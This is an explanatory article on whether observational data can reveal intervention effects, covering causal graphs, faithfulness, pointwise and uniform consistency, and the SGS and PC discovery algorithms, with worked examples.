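# Can observational data reliably reveal the effects of interventions?

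## What does it take to predict an intervention from observations?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals with the consequences of changing something. In an experiment, a researcher sets one variable, often by a coin flip, and then measures another. Observational data come from a population that nobody has interfered with, and in many fields researchers have little other data. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual reasons: the experiment would be too expensive, unethical or technically impossible. Researchers want to use observational data to learn an intervention effect, which is how the distribution of one variable changes when someone sets another from outside rather than merely observing it.

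Spirtes (2010), in *Introduction to Causal Inference*, imagines that people who drink a glass or two of red wine a day have fewer heart attacks. An insurer can use that fact to set premiums without knowing why it holds. An epidemiologist deciding whether to recommend strong incentives to drink wine needs to know the reason. Perhaps wine has no effect, and some socio-economic factor leads people both to drink moderately and to live healthily. The incentives would then bring a different sort of person into the group of wine drinkers, so the heart attack rate among the old drinkers would be the wrong number for predicting what the incentives would do.

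### One table, three explanations

Take two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, and suppose the sample is so large that the proportions are exact. Half the population has X = 1. Among these people the chance that Y = 1 is 0.8, and among the rest it is 0.2. In symbols, P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2, where the bar means "given". The whole population then looks like this:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
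|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose first that X causes Y and nothing else connects them. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 if we set X to 1 for everybody, and 0.2 if we set X to 0 for everybody. The effect of X on Y is the difference, 0.6.

Now suppose that Y causes X. A fair coin flip determines Y, and X then equals 1 with probability 0.8 if Y = 1 and 0.2 if Y = 0. This process produces the same four numbers. But X is now only a result of Y, so setting X has zero effect on Y.

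Finally, suppose that neither X nor Y causes the other and a hidden variable U causes both. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, use a construction that works for any table of this kind. U has four values, one for each cell, with the same probabilities as the cells, and its value determines both X and Y. The effect of X on Y is again 0. A U that doesn't just restate the table can also produce it. For example, U could be a fair coin that X and Y each match, independently, about 89 percent of the time.

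If X and Y have a hidden common cause and there is also an arrow from X to Y, the range of possible effects is even wider. If X were set to 1 for everybody, the half who had X = 1 anyway would contribute 0.4 to the chance that Y = 1. Nobody has observed the other half with X = 1, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, and the total could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. The same reasoning for X = 0 gives a total between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect could therefore be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8, so the table does not determine even its sign.

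None of this depends on the particular numbers. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) includes a proof that any joint distribution of two discrete variables can be produced by a causal model in either direction, with the random noise independent of the cause. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) gives a short explanation. Any P(X,Y) can be factored as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y), and a hidden cause can have whatever distribution the data require. A larger sample would not help, because the table already assumes an unlimited one, so predicting the effect requires something besides data. The effect is not identifiable, meaning that the full population distribution of the measured variables, together with the assumptions so far, does not determine it uniquely.

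### Causal graphs and the rule for interventions

Researchers usually state the extra assumptions with a causal graph, technically a directed acyclic graph (DAG). It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. A is a direct cause of B if changing the setting of A changes the distribution of B while all the other variables in the graph are held at some fixed setting.

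The Markov assumption connects the graph to probabilities. It holds that each variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are given. An equivalent statement is that the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, known as the Markov factorisation:

P(x₁, …, xₖ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₖ | direct causes of xₖ)

Deleting the factor for X and substituting x for X in all the remaining factors gives the distribution after someone sets X to a value x. On the diagram, this means erasing every arrow into X. The rule assumes that the intervention replaces whatever used to determine X and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the result as P(y | do(x)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x).

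Applying the rule to the table gives the three answers above. If X causes Y, the factorisation is P(x)P(y | x). Deleting P(x) leaves P(y | x), so the effect is 0.8 − 0.2. If Y causes X, the factorisation is P(y)P(x | y). Deleting P(x | y) leaves P(y), which is 0.5 whatever value X is set to. With the common cause, the factorisation is P(u)P(x | u)P(y | u). Deleting P(x | u) and averaging over U gives P(y), which is again 0.5.

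Conditioning, by contrast, keeps every factor and selects the cases where X happened to equal x, and those cases carry information about the causes of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas do not cause migraines. She eats a banana on 26 percent of days (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), and she has the deficiency on 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent, of those days. Her chance of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 given that she ate a banana and 0.12 given that she did not. If someone makes her eat a banana or takes it away, her potassium level is what it would have been anyway, so her chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 in both cases.

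The difficult part is getting the right causal graph. Once a researcher has it and has measured all the variables in it, they can calculate the effect of an intervention.

### Linear models and hidden causes

Much of the theory uses simple linear structural models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent error, usually Gaussian. The weights are called structural coefficients. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, interpret each coefficient as a direct effect, meaning the change in the expected value of the effect when an intervention raises the cause by one unit and affects other variables only through that cause. An intervention that sets X to c replaces the equation for X with X = c.

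Robins and his co-authors illustrate the trouble with smoking. Let X be the number of cigarettes smoked in a year, Y a later measure of disease, and Z everything that influences both, with all three variables rescaled to have variance 1:

X = aZ + error, Y = bX + cZ + error

The effect of smoking on disease is b. The correlation between the two is b + ac, where ac is the contribution of Z. If Z is missing from the data, it is an unmeasured confounder, which is an unrecorded common cause of two studied variables. The data then give only the sum b + ac, which is not enough to determine b or ac.

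If Z is in the data, a researcher can adjust for it. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is the correlation that remains after linear adjustment for Z. Writing r for ordinary correlations, it equals

(r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

In a linear Gaussian model, X and Y are independent given Z exactly when their partial correlation given Z is zero, so one can check conditional independence using correlations.

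### Which independences a graph entails

The paths between two variables in a graph determine whether the graph implies that the variables are independent. A path may follow arrows forwards or backwards, and each link in it is one of three kinds.

A chain has the form A → B → C. On a gas grill, the knob controls the gas level, which controls the flame. Knob and flame vary together, but among grills with the same gas level, knowing the knob's position doesn't help predict the flame. In a linear chain with coefficients 0.8 and 0.5, the two ends have a correlation of 0.4, and adjusting for the middle variable leaves 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.

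In a fork, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. For example, countries with more breeding storks have more human births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest land area as the common cause. If that is the whole explanation, the correlation disappears among countries of equal size.

In a collider, A → B ← C, conditioning on B has the opposite effect and makes the independent causes A and C dependent. Flat batteries and broken starter motors are presumably unrelated across all cars. Among cars that will not start, however, they are dependent, because a car with a good battery probably has a bad starter. If two independent causes each have correlation 0.6 with their common effect, adjusting for the effect gives them a partial correlation of −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56.

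The general rule, d-separation, combines these cases. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has nothing downstream of it in S. If S blocks every path between A and C, it d-separates them, and the Markov assumption then implies that A and C are independent given S.

Discovery must instead infer the graph from independences, and the Markov assumption is too weak for this because it never implies that two variables are dependent. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables entails no independences, so it is compatible with any distribution. Researchers usually also assume faithfulness, which means that the only conditional independences in the population are those the causal graph entails. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8 in the smoking model, smoking has a large effect on disease, but the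 confounder exactly offsets it (b + ac = 0), so the two are uncorrelated. Faithfulness rules such cases out. Philosophers have argued over whether it should, but *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) still describes Markov and faithfulness as the field's baseline assumptions.

### How far the assumptions go

A further assumption, causal sufficiency, is that there are no unmeasured confounders, meaning that the data include every common direct cause of any two measured variables. Even with all three assumptions and an unlimited sample, independences narrow the graph down only to a Markov equivalence class, the set of causal graphs that entail the same conditional independences. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, cite the result that two graphs are equivalent if they connect the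 same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

With two dependent variables, X → Y and Y → X are equivalent, which is the same problem as in the table. With three variables, what the data can determine depends on which variables are independent, and under what conditions. Suppose X and Z are dependent, but independent given Y, and there are no other independences. Then X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all fit, and X affects Z only in the first. If instead X and Z are independent, but dependent given Y, only X → Y ← Z fits. The data then determine the direction of both arrows, without any information about which variable came first in time.

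Any graph in a Markov equivalence class will do for ordinary prediction, but the graphs give different predictions for interventions, so Spirtes insists that a method should output the whole class rather than one arbitrarily chosen graph. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the class. Classes are known to be small on average if there are no loops, there are no unmeasured confounders, and all graphs are equally likely. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that dropping any one of these conditions can make the expected size exponentially large. Assuming that the graph is sparse, with few arrows for its number of variables, is enough to have this effect.

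If there may be unmeasured confounders, even the pattern that pointed to X → Y ← Z doesn't establish that X or Z causes Y. The pattern fits equally well if one hidden variable causes X and Y and another causes Y and Z, with no arrows among the three measured variables.

Background knowledge can narrow down the possible causal graphs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem of Pearl's that the probability distribution determines a unique graph if the time order of the variables is known, there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values has positive probability, and the graph has no superfluous arrows. Restricting the form of the equations can also help choose between graphs that would otherwise fit the data equally well. For example, assuming linear equations helps if the errors are non-Gaussian, but not if they are Gaussian.

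### The puzzle

Common wisdom in statistics also holds that we can consistently estimate a causal effect from observational data only if we know the time order of the variables and measure and adjust for all the confounders. (Loosely, an estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows.) The two-variable table shows why. If we don't know the time order, Y might be causing X, and if we haven't adjusted for all the confounders, some U might be causing both.

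In the early 1990s, however, the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines published procedures that seemed to need neither, as did Pearl and Thomas Verma. Given the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, the procedures were provably consistent even when the time order was unknown and there might be hidden common causes. Robins and Wasserman called this claim "startling" in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*.

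Part of the explanation is that the procedures may return "no conclusion", as they do when given only two statistically dependent variables. In the smoking example, they reach a conclusion only if smoking and disease are uncorrelated. Faithfulness then rules out an exact cancellation, so the effect must be zero.

But sometimes they reach a positive conclusion, which is harder to reconcile with the common wisdom. Robins and colleagues give a case where confounding by unmeasured variables can be ruled out without an experiment. Three variables, X, Y and Z, occur in that order, and we want to know whether Y causes Z. A hidden variable R may influence both Y and Z, and another, S, may influence both X and Z. Suppose that every pair of X, Y and Z is dependent, and that the only independence is between X and Z given Y. If S influenced both X and Z, they would stay dependent with Y held fixed, so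 it does not. If R influenced both Y and Z, then Y would be a collider on the path X → Y ← R → Z, and holding Y fixed would make X and Z dependent, so R does not confound Y and Z either. Only an arrow from Y to Z can then explain why they are dependent.

Members of both camps wrote *Uniform consistency in causal inference*: Robins, an epidemiologist; Larry Wasserman, a statistician; and Scheines and Spirtes. They found no mistake in the consistency proofs. Their explanation was that "consistent" can mean two things, and that the graph-based procedures satisfy only the weaker one.

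## What does it mean for a method to be reliable in the long run?

Both kinds of consistency concern what happens as a sample grows, whereas identifiability concerns only the exact population distribution. Researchers have only samples, so even when an effect is identifiable, there may be no method that leads from samples to the right answer.

Genin points out in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* that identifiability alone does not guarantee that any method converges on the right answer. An artificial example is whether the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 is rational, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. The exact distribution settles this because it fixes the mean. But suppose some method converged on the right answer for every possible mean. If the mean is a particular fraction, then at some sample size the method returns "rational" with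 probability above 0.9. The same is true for every mean in a small interval around that fraction, since a tiny change in the mean barely changes the probabilities of samples of that size. That interval contains another fraction, which has its own smaller interval where the method returns "rational" with probability above 0.9 at some larger sample size. We can repeat this step, choosing each new interval to leave out one more fraction from a list of all the fractions, so that the intervals close in on a mean that is not a fraction. For that mean, the method keeps returning "rational" with probability above 0.9 at larger and larger sample sizes, so it does not converge on the right answer.

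### A test with three outputs

Zhang and Spirtes define consistency first for tests, largely following Robins and colleagues. Let θ be the effect of interest and θ₀ a particular value of it, often zero. The null hypothesis is that θ = θ₀, and the alternative is that θ ≠ θ₀. A test consists of a rule φₙ for each sample size n, which takes the n observations and returns 0 to accept the null hypothesis, 1 to reject it, or 2 for "no conclusion".

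Causal tests need the third output, "no conclusion", because one population distribution can be compatible with both hypotheses. Suppose two variables are dependent and their time order is unknown. Samples look the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so a test of whether X has zero effect on Y has the same chance of giving each answer in both cases. Accepting is a mistake if X causes Y, and rejecting is a mistake if Y causes X, so a test that avoids both mistakes in the long run must return "no conclusion". Unmeasured confounders create the same difficulty even if the full distributions differ, because the distributions of the measured variables may be the same.

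Because "no conclusion" never counts as an error, a test that always returns 2 never makes one. Zhang and Spirtes exclude such tests with a non-triviality condition, which requires that for at least one allowed distribution, either the probability of accepting or the probability of rejecting approaches 1. This condition is very weak, since a test can meet it while returning 2 for every other distribution.

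Robins and colleagues construct a non-trivial test for a version of the smoking problem in which exposure and disease are yes-or-no variables and the confounder is missing from the data. The test compares the proportion of people with the disease among the exposed and the unexposed. If the difference is smaller than √(ln n / n), which is about 0.083 for 1,000 people and 0.011 for 100,000, the test accepts the hypothesis that exposure has no effect. Otherwise it returns "no conclusion". Because it never rejects that hypothesis, it can't establish that smoking causes disease.

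### Pointwise and uniform consistency

The definitions use three sets of population distributions. A causal graph is allowed if it is compatible with background knowledge and with the assumptions, such as Markov and faithfulness. Ω₀ contains every distribution that some allowed graph could produce with θ = θ₀, and Ω₁ is defined the same way with θ ≠ θ₀. For δ > 0, Ω₁(δ) is the part of Ω₁ that some allowed graph could produce with θ at least δ away from θ₀. Pⁿ is the probability of a result when n independent observations come from the distribution P.

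| | Pointwise consistency | Uniform consistency |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | for every P in Ω₀, Pⁿ(φₙ = 1) → 0 | sup over P in Ω₀ of Pⁿ(φₙ = 1) → 0 |
| False acceptances | for every P in Ω₁, Pⁿ(φₙ = 0) → 0 | for every δ > 0, sup over P in Ω₁(δ) of Pⁿ(φₙ = 0) → 0 |

The arrow means that for any tolerance ε, say 0.05, there is a sample size n₀ such that the probability of error stays below ε for all samples of size n₀ or larger. Under pointwise consistency, n₀ can depend on the distribution P, so no single sample size may be large enough for every distribution.

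Uniform consistency is defined using the supremum, written "sup", of the probability of error across all the distributions. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Here it is the worst-case chance of error, even if no single distribution attains it. If the worst case is below 0.05 at some sample size, the chance of error is below 0.05 for every distribution at that size. The same n₀ therefore works for all of them, and a researcher can choose it without knowing which distribution is true.

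*Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) describes the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence as a swap of two quantifiers. Under pointwise convergence, for every possible truth there is an amount of evidence that suffices, but the amount may depend on which one is true. Under uniform convergence, there is a single amount of evidence that suffices for every possible truth.

The margin δ applies only to false acceptances. An effect very close to θ₀ can produce data almost indistinguishable from the data under θ₀, so a test that reliably accepts a true null hypothesis will also accept when the effect is slightly different. The definition does not count these mistakes if the effect is less than δ from θ₀. The worst-case error probability must still approach zero for every δ, however small, but n₀ can depend on δ, so a smaller margin may require a larger sample.

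### Is the mean exactly zero?

The role of the margin is easier to see in an example without causation. In *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012) ask whether the unknown mean μ of a normal distribution with variance 1 is exactly zero.

The average of n independent draws has a standard deviation of 1/√n around μ. The usual test at the 5 percent significance level rejects μ = 0 if the average is more than 1.96/√n from zero. To reject with probability 80 percent when μ is not zero (80 percent power), the true mean has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard deviations away. So |μ|√n must be about 2.80, which gives

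n ≈ 2.80² / μ² ≈ 7.85 / μ²

The researcher needs about 785 draws if the true mean μ is 0.1, about 78,500 if it is 0.01, and about 7.85 million if it is 0.001. With only 785 draws and a true mean of 0.01, the test rejects about 6 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent rejection rate if the mean were zero.

This test is not yet consistent, because it falsely rejects 5 percent of the time however large the sample. We can fix this by requiring stronger evidence to reject μ = 0 as the sample grows. Suppose the test accepts μ = 0 whenever the average is within √(ln n / n) of zero, the same threshold as in the smoking test, and rejects otherwise. The chance of a false rejection is then about 0.9 percent with 1,000 draws and 0.07 percent with 100,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. For any particular non-zero mean, the threshold eventually becomes much smaller than the mean's distance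 from zero, so the chance of a false acceptance also goes to zero and the test is pointwise consistent.

Without a margin, though, the worst case doesn't improve as the sample grows, because at any sample size some non-zero means are so close to zero that the test almost always accepts. Every other test has the same problem. With a million draws, any test's chance of accepting differs by at most about 4 percentage points between μ = 0 and μ = 0.0001, so a test that accepts 95 percent of the time when the mean is zero must accept at least 91 percent of the time when it is 0.0001.

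With a margin of 0.1, accepting a mean of zero counts as an error only if the true mean is at least 0.1 away from zero. The hardest of these means to detect are 0.1 and −0.1, so a sample large enough for them is large enough for the rest. With 2,000 draws, the stricter test has about a 0.6 percent chance of a false rejection and at most about a 4 percent chance of a false acceptance. Both figures go to zero as n grows, and the same holds for any other fixed margin. The test is therefore uniformly consistent in the sense Zhang and Spirtes define.

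Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also conclude that, for some means, any consistent method for this question must first return "zero" with high probability and then, with more data, return "not zero" with high probability. If μ = 0.01, the stricter test accepts zero about 99 percent of the time with 1,000 draws and almost never with a million. This change happens even without an unlucky sample, because a method that accepts zero when the mean is zero must also accept it, for a while, when the mean is close enough to zero.

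In this example, a researcher who wrongly concludes early on that the mean is zero is off by only 0.01. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson say that a large enough randomised trial can likewise miss only an effect too small to matter in practice, whereas a researcher drawing causal conclusions from observational data may miss a large effect even with a large sample. This difference matters for the definition because δ measures the distance between effects, but a test is hard when the effects produce similar data. For a normal mean, an effect of a given size always shows up in the data to the same extent, but an effect of smoking may barely show up if a confounder nearly offsets it.

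### Estimates and confidence regions

An estimator returns a value for θ rather than testing a particular value. In causal inference, it too needs an option to abstain, because if two allowed models produce the same data but have different effects, its estimates cannot converge to both. Robins and colleagues call θ "identified at P" if it has the same value in every allowed model that agrees with P about the measured variables. An effect may be identified at some distributions and not at others. For example, given faithfulness, the effect of smoking on disease is identified only where smoking and disease are independent.

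They therefore use a generalised estimator, which may return a set of values. A set with one member is an ordinary estimate, and the whole number line means no estimate. Intermediate answers are also possible. For the two-variable table with both an arrow and a hidden common cause, the range from −0.2 to 0.8 would be a reasonable answer.

The error of a generalised estimator is the distance from the true effect to the nearest value in the set it returns. Pointwise consistency requires that, for every allowed model and every ε > 0, the probability of an error larger than ε goes to zero. Uniform consistency requires the supremum of that probability over all allowed models to go to zero. This definition needs no separate δ because ε already allows for small errors. An estimator that always returned the whole number line would have zero error, so a non-triviality condition again requires that,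 for at least one distribution, the probability of returning a single value approaches 1.

The average of n draws is a uniformly consistent estimator of a normal mean μ, because the distribution of its error is the same for every μ. About 385 draws are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of μ with probability 95 percent, whatever μ is. However, no sample size is large enough to tell every non-zero mean from zero.

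Confidence regions are different, because their definition already contains the worst case. A region Iₙ has asymptotic confidence level 1 − α if

lim inf (as n → ∞) of inf over (P, G) of Pⁿ(θ is in Iₙ) ≥ 1 − α

where G is the causal graph. The infimum, "inf", is the counterpart of the supremum, the largest number that none of the probabilities falls below. In words, the worst-case chance of containing the true effect must in the long run be at least 95 percent, or whatever level 1 − α is. Robins and colleagues remark that there does not appear to be a useful pointwise version.

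Suppose a researcher reports "exactly zero" if the stricter test accepts μ = 0, and otherwise reports the usual interval, the average plus or minus 1.96/√n. For each fixed mean, the chance that the report contains the truth approaches 95 percent or more as the number of draws grows. But take μ = 0.01 and 10,000 draws. The test accepts zero about 98 percent of the time, which makes the report wrong. In the remaining cases the average is so far from zero that the interval misses 0.01 too, so this "95 percent interval" never contains the truth. With a million draws it contains the truth about 95 percent of the time, but that does not help a researcher who has 10,000. Researchers report an interval to convey how uncertain they are with the data they have, and they do not know μ, so the stated level has to hold at that sample size whatever μ is.

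A region that always includes every possible value is never wrong, so the definition needs a further requirement to make the region useful. Robins and colleagues call a confidence procedure consistent if it eventually excludes false values. Zhang and Spirtes build regions by testing every possible value of θ and sorting the values into accepted, rejected and undecided. In the long run, the chance of rejecting the true value must not exceed α. For the normal mean, no value is undecided, and the accepted values form the usual interval, which extends about 0.07 on either side of the average with 785 draws. For a causal effect that is not identifiable, usually every value is undecided.

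### After n observations

Suppose a researcher has made 785 draws and the ordinary 5 percent test has not rejected a mean of zero. If the true mean were 0.1 or more away from zero, a test like this would have rejected at least 80 percent of the time. The researcher could have worked this out before collecting any data, without knowing the true mean.

With only a pointwise guarantee, researchers know that the chance of error will eventually become small and stay small, but not whether it has done so yet. Robins and colleagues explain that the necessary sample size n₀(ε) then depends on the unknown distribution P. To find out whether 785 observations are enough, researchers would have to know the distribution that generated them, in which case they might not need the test. Accordingly, in *Error probabilities for inference of causal directions*, Zhang treats control over error at a finite sample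 size as dependent on the kind of consistency a procedure can achieve. Under Markov and faithfulness alone, without substantial background knowledge, causal procedures in general achieve only pointwise consistency.

Even a uniform guarantee may say less than it seems to. In the definition Zhang and Spirtes use, it limits wrong answers and not silence. A test of the normal mean that returns only "not zero" or "no conclusion" can never falsely accept, so it is uniformly consistent without any help from a margin. But if the mean is tiny, it may return "no conclusion" for a very long time, and nobody can say in advance how long. Genin uses a stricter notion, on which a method must return the correct answer with high probability once the sample reaches a size known in advance. (A method can also limit its chance of a wrong answer at every sample size without promising when it will answer, which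 is known as statistical decidability.)

### Carnap's complaint

Philosophers defended inductive methods by their long-run behaviour well before causal discovery algorithms existed. Lin traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1878 considered how to estimate the proportion of white balls in an urn from random draws. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the same standard in the 1920s, and frequentist statisticians now generally regard consistency as a minimum requirement for a method.

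In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction by its long-run convergence. His "straight rule" is to conjecture that the long-run frequency of an outcome equals its frequency so far. If the frequency approaches a limit, so do the conjectures. Rudolf Carnap replied in 1945 that infinitely many other rules have the same property. One is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. After three heads in three tosses, the straight rule gives 1 and Laplace's rule gives 0.8. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they give 0.700 and 0.6996. Because both rules converge to the same limit, we can't use convergence to choose between them after three tosses.

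Much worse rules also converge. Someone could pick numbers out of a hat for the first million tosses and follow the straight rule from then on, and their conjectures would approach the limit just as surely. Juhl points out that if convergence is the only constraint, too many other rules are as good as the straight rule. One way to exclude some of them, which Juhl examines, is to require that a rule also be optimally fast.

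The complaint applies equally to causal discovery. A program that draws arrows at random until it has 100,000 cases, and then switches to a pointwise consistent algorithm, is itself pointwise consistent. Few real studies would have enough cases to get past the random stage. Yet Kelly and Mayo-Wilson report that, for many published discovery algorithms, nobody has claimed more than consistency. Those algorithms may still behave well on ordinary samples, but pointwise consistency gives no reason to think so.

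Lin replies to Carnap that we should not settle for convergence if we can have more. If we check ravens one by one to find out whether all of them are black, we can assume that we would eventually see a non-black raven if there is one. But no fixed number of ravens is enough to guarantee the right answer in every possible case, so uniform convergence is impossible. We can still ask for pointwise convergence together with stability, which means that a method never abandons the right answer once it has it.

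Requiring stability as well constrains the method from the start. Suppose a method returns "not all are black" after ten black ravens. If every raven is in fact black, convergence requires it to switch to "all are black" eventually, say after the fiftieth. But if the first non-black raven is the sixtieth, the first fifty observations are the same, so the method returns the right answer after ten ravens and switches to the wrong one after fifty, which violates stability. A stable, convergent method therefore cannot return "not all are black" while every raven observed so far has been black.

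Statistical problems do not allow stability in this strict form. Although the sixtieth raven settles the question permanently, in a statistical problem an unlucky run of draws can always lead a method away from a correct answer.

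## How do causal discovery algorithms converge on the truth?

The discovery procedures that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published combine logical inference with a statistical test. Given a complete and correct list of the independences in a population, the inference determines which causal graphs could have produced them. The test estimates that list from a sample. A proof of convergence has to show that the inference is sound and that the estimated list eventually becomes correct as the sample grows.

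A graph with four variables is enough to follow both parts. X1 and X2 cause X3, X3 causes X4, and there are no other arrows. Zhang and Spirtes call this a canonical case. Here is a linear Gaussian version in which every variable has variance 1:

X3 = 0.6·X1 + 0.6·X2 + error, X4 = 0.5·X3 + error

X1 and X2 are uncorrelated. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with X3 and 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) with X4, and the correlation between X3 and X4 is 0.5. Suppose a researcher knows the population distribution exactly, but knows neither the graph nor the time order, and wants the effect of X3 on X4. That effect is 0.5 in the true graph but would be zero if the arrow ran from X4 to X3. Assume for now that there are no unmeasured confounders.

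### Removing lines and drawing arrows

The SGS algorithm, named for its three authors' initials, checks whether each pair of variables is independent given each possible set of the others. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair has four possible sets to hold fixed (neither of the other two variables, either one, or both), which makes 24 checks. In our population, five of these checks find independence. X1 and X2 are independent when nothing is held fixed. X1 and X4 are independent given X3, and also given X2 and X3. X2 and X4 are independent given X3, and also given X1 and X3.

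The algorithm first draws a line between every two variables, then removes a line if its two variables are independent given some set of the others. That removes X1—X2, X1—X4 and X2—X4. The lines X1—X3, X2—X3 and X3—X4 remain.

The algorithm next finds the colliders by checking every trio X—Y—Z in which no line joins X and Z. Y is a collider if X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y, and it is not a collider if they are dependent given every set that leaves Y out. X1 and X2 have a partial correlation of about −0.56 given X3, and the same given X3 and X4, so the algorithm draws X1 → X3 ← X2. X1 and X4 are dependent unless X3 is held fixed, so X3 is not a collider between them, and the same is true for X2 and X4.

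Finally, the algorithm directs any lines whose direction follows from the earlier steps. An arrow from X4 to X3 would create the collider X1 → X3 ← X4, which the previous step excluded, so the arrow must be X3 → X4. Larger graphs need two more rules. One directs a line when the opposite direction would close a loop. The other, which Christopher Meek added in 1995, directs a line when the opposite direction would later force either a loop or a forbidden collider.

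No undirected lines are left, so this graph is the only member of its Markov equivalence class. Deleting the factor for X3 from the Markov factorisation does not change P(x4 | x3), so setting X3 to a value by intervention gives the same distribution for X4 as observing X3 at that value. In the linear model, the effect of X3 on X4 equals their correlation, 0.5. For binary variables, Robins and colleagues give the effect as P(X4=1 | X3=1) − P(X4=1 | X3=0).

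### Where each assumption does its work

Keeping a line requires only the Markov assumption. Suppose there is no arrow between two variables. At least one of them, say X, is not an effect of the other, Y. The Markov assumption then makes X and Y independent given Y's direct causes, and the search would have found that set of causes. So if no set of variables makes X and Y independent, there must be an arrow between them.

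Removing a line requires faithfulness, or at least the part that Spirtes and Zhang call adjacency-faithfulness, which says that two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whatever else is held fixed. Zhang and Spirtes compare the true graph with a rival in which X4 causes X3, and X1 and X2 each cause both X3 and X4. If the arrows from X1 and X2 have coefficients of 0.3 to X4 and about 0.55 to X3, and the arrow from X4 to X3 has a coefficient of about 0.17, the rival produces exactly the same correlations as the true graph, even though X3 has no effect on X4 in the rival. There, X1 and X4 are independent given X3 only because the direct effect of X1 on X4 cancels the dependence that comes from holding their common effect X3 fixed. Faithfulness rules out this cancellation, which the Markov assumption allows.

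The collider step is mixed. Provided the lines are correct, both of its rules follow from the Markov assumption. However, they don't cover the case where one set containing Y makes X and Z independent and so does another set without Y. Faithfulness implies that this never happens. (Conservative variants of the algorithm check for it and leave such trios undecided.)

SGS is impractical for even 20 variables, which give about 50 million questions. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies more heavily on faithfulness to save work. It first holds nothing fixed, then one variable at a time, then two, and so on, using only variables that still have a line to one member of the pair. This is enough because a variable's direct causes never lose their lines to it. To find colliders, PC checks which variables it held fixed when it removed a line. X3 is a collider between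 X1 and X2 because PC removed their line with nothing held fixed, but it is not a collider between X1 and X4 because PC removed that line while holding X3 fixed.

If PC takes our four variables in numerical order, it runs 17 independence tests instead of 24. The reduction is far greater in large sparse graphs, but the number of tests can still grow exponentially with the largest number of neighbours any variable has. In *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*, Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) give an algorithm that often needs far fewer tests. They also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. If the equivalence class contains a group of s variables that are all joined to each other by undirected lines, any method based on independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests.

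### From a correct list to a large sample

With a sample, each question becomes a hypothesis test. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, study the Gaussian case, where the test estimates a partial correlation r and converts it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). If s variables are held fixed, the test declares dependence when

|z| > c / √(n − s − 3)

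The cut-off c depends on the significance level α. It is 1.96 for α = 0.05 and 2.58 for α = 0.01.

The proof of pointwise consistency holds the true graph and distribution fixed. The number of questions is then fixed too (at most 24 with four variables), and the output is the correct equivalence class if every test result is correct. The chance of a wrong output is therefore at most the sum of the chances of error on the individual questions, so it is enough to show that each of these chances goes to zero.

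When two variables are independent, the test wrongly rejects independence with probability α, so α has to fall towards zero as the sample grows.

When the variables are dependent, the true value of z is nonzero, and the estimate approaches it, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The test will find the dependence once c/√(n − s − 3) is well below the size of that true value. Lowering α raises c, but only about as fast as √(2 ln(1/α)). With α = 1/n, the threshold for z is roughly √(2 ln n / n), which eventually falls below any fixed positive number, so the chance of missing the dependence also goes to zero.

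If α falls too fast, the test will miss some correlations however large the sample. With α = e⁻ⁿ, for example, the threshold settles near √2, and the test would never detect a correlation weaker than about 0.89. Any rate of decrease slower than exponential works. Kalisch and Bühlmann give a schedule for which the chance of a mistake in the lines shrinks almost exponentially, in proportion to exp(−Cn/ln n), but the constant C depends on the true distribution, which the researcher does not know.

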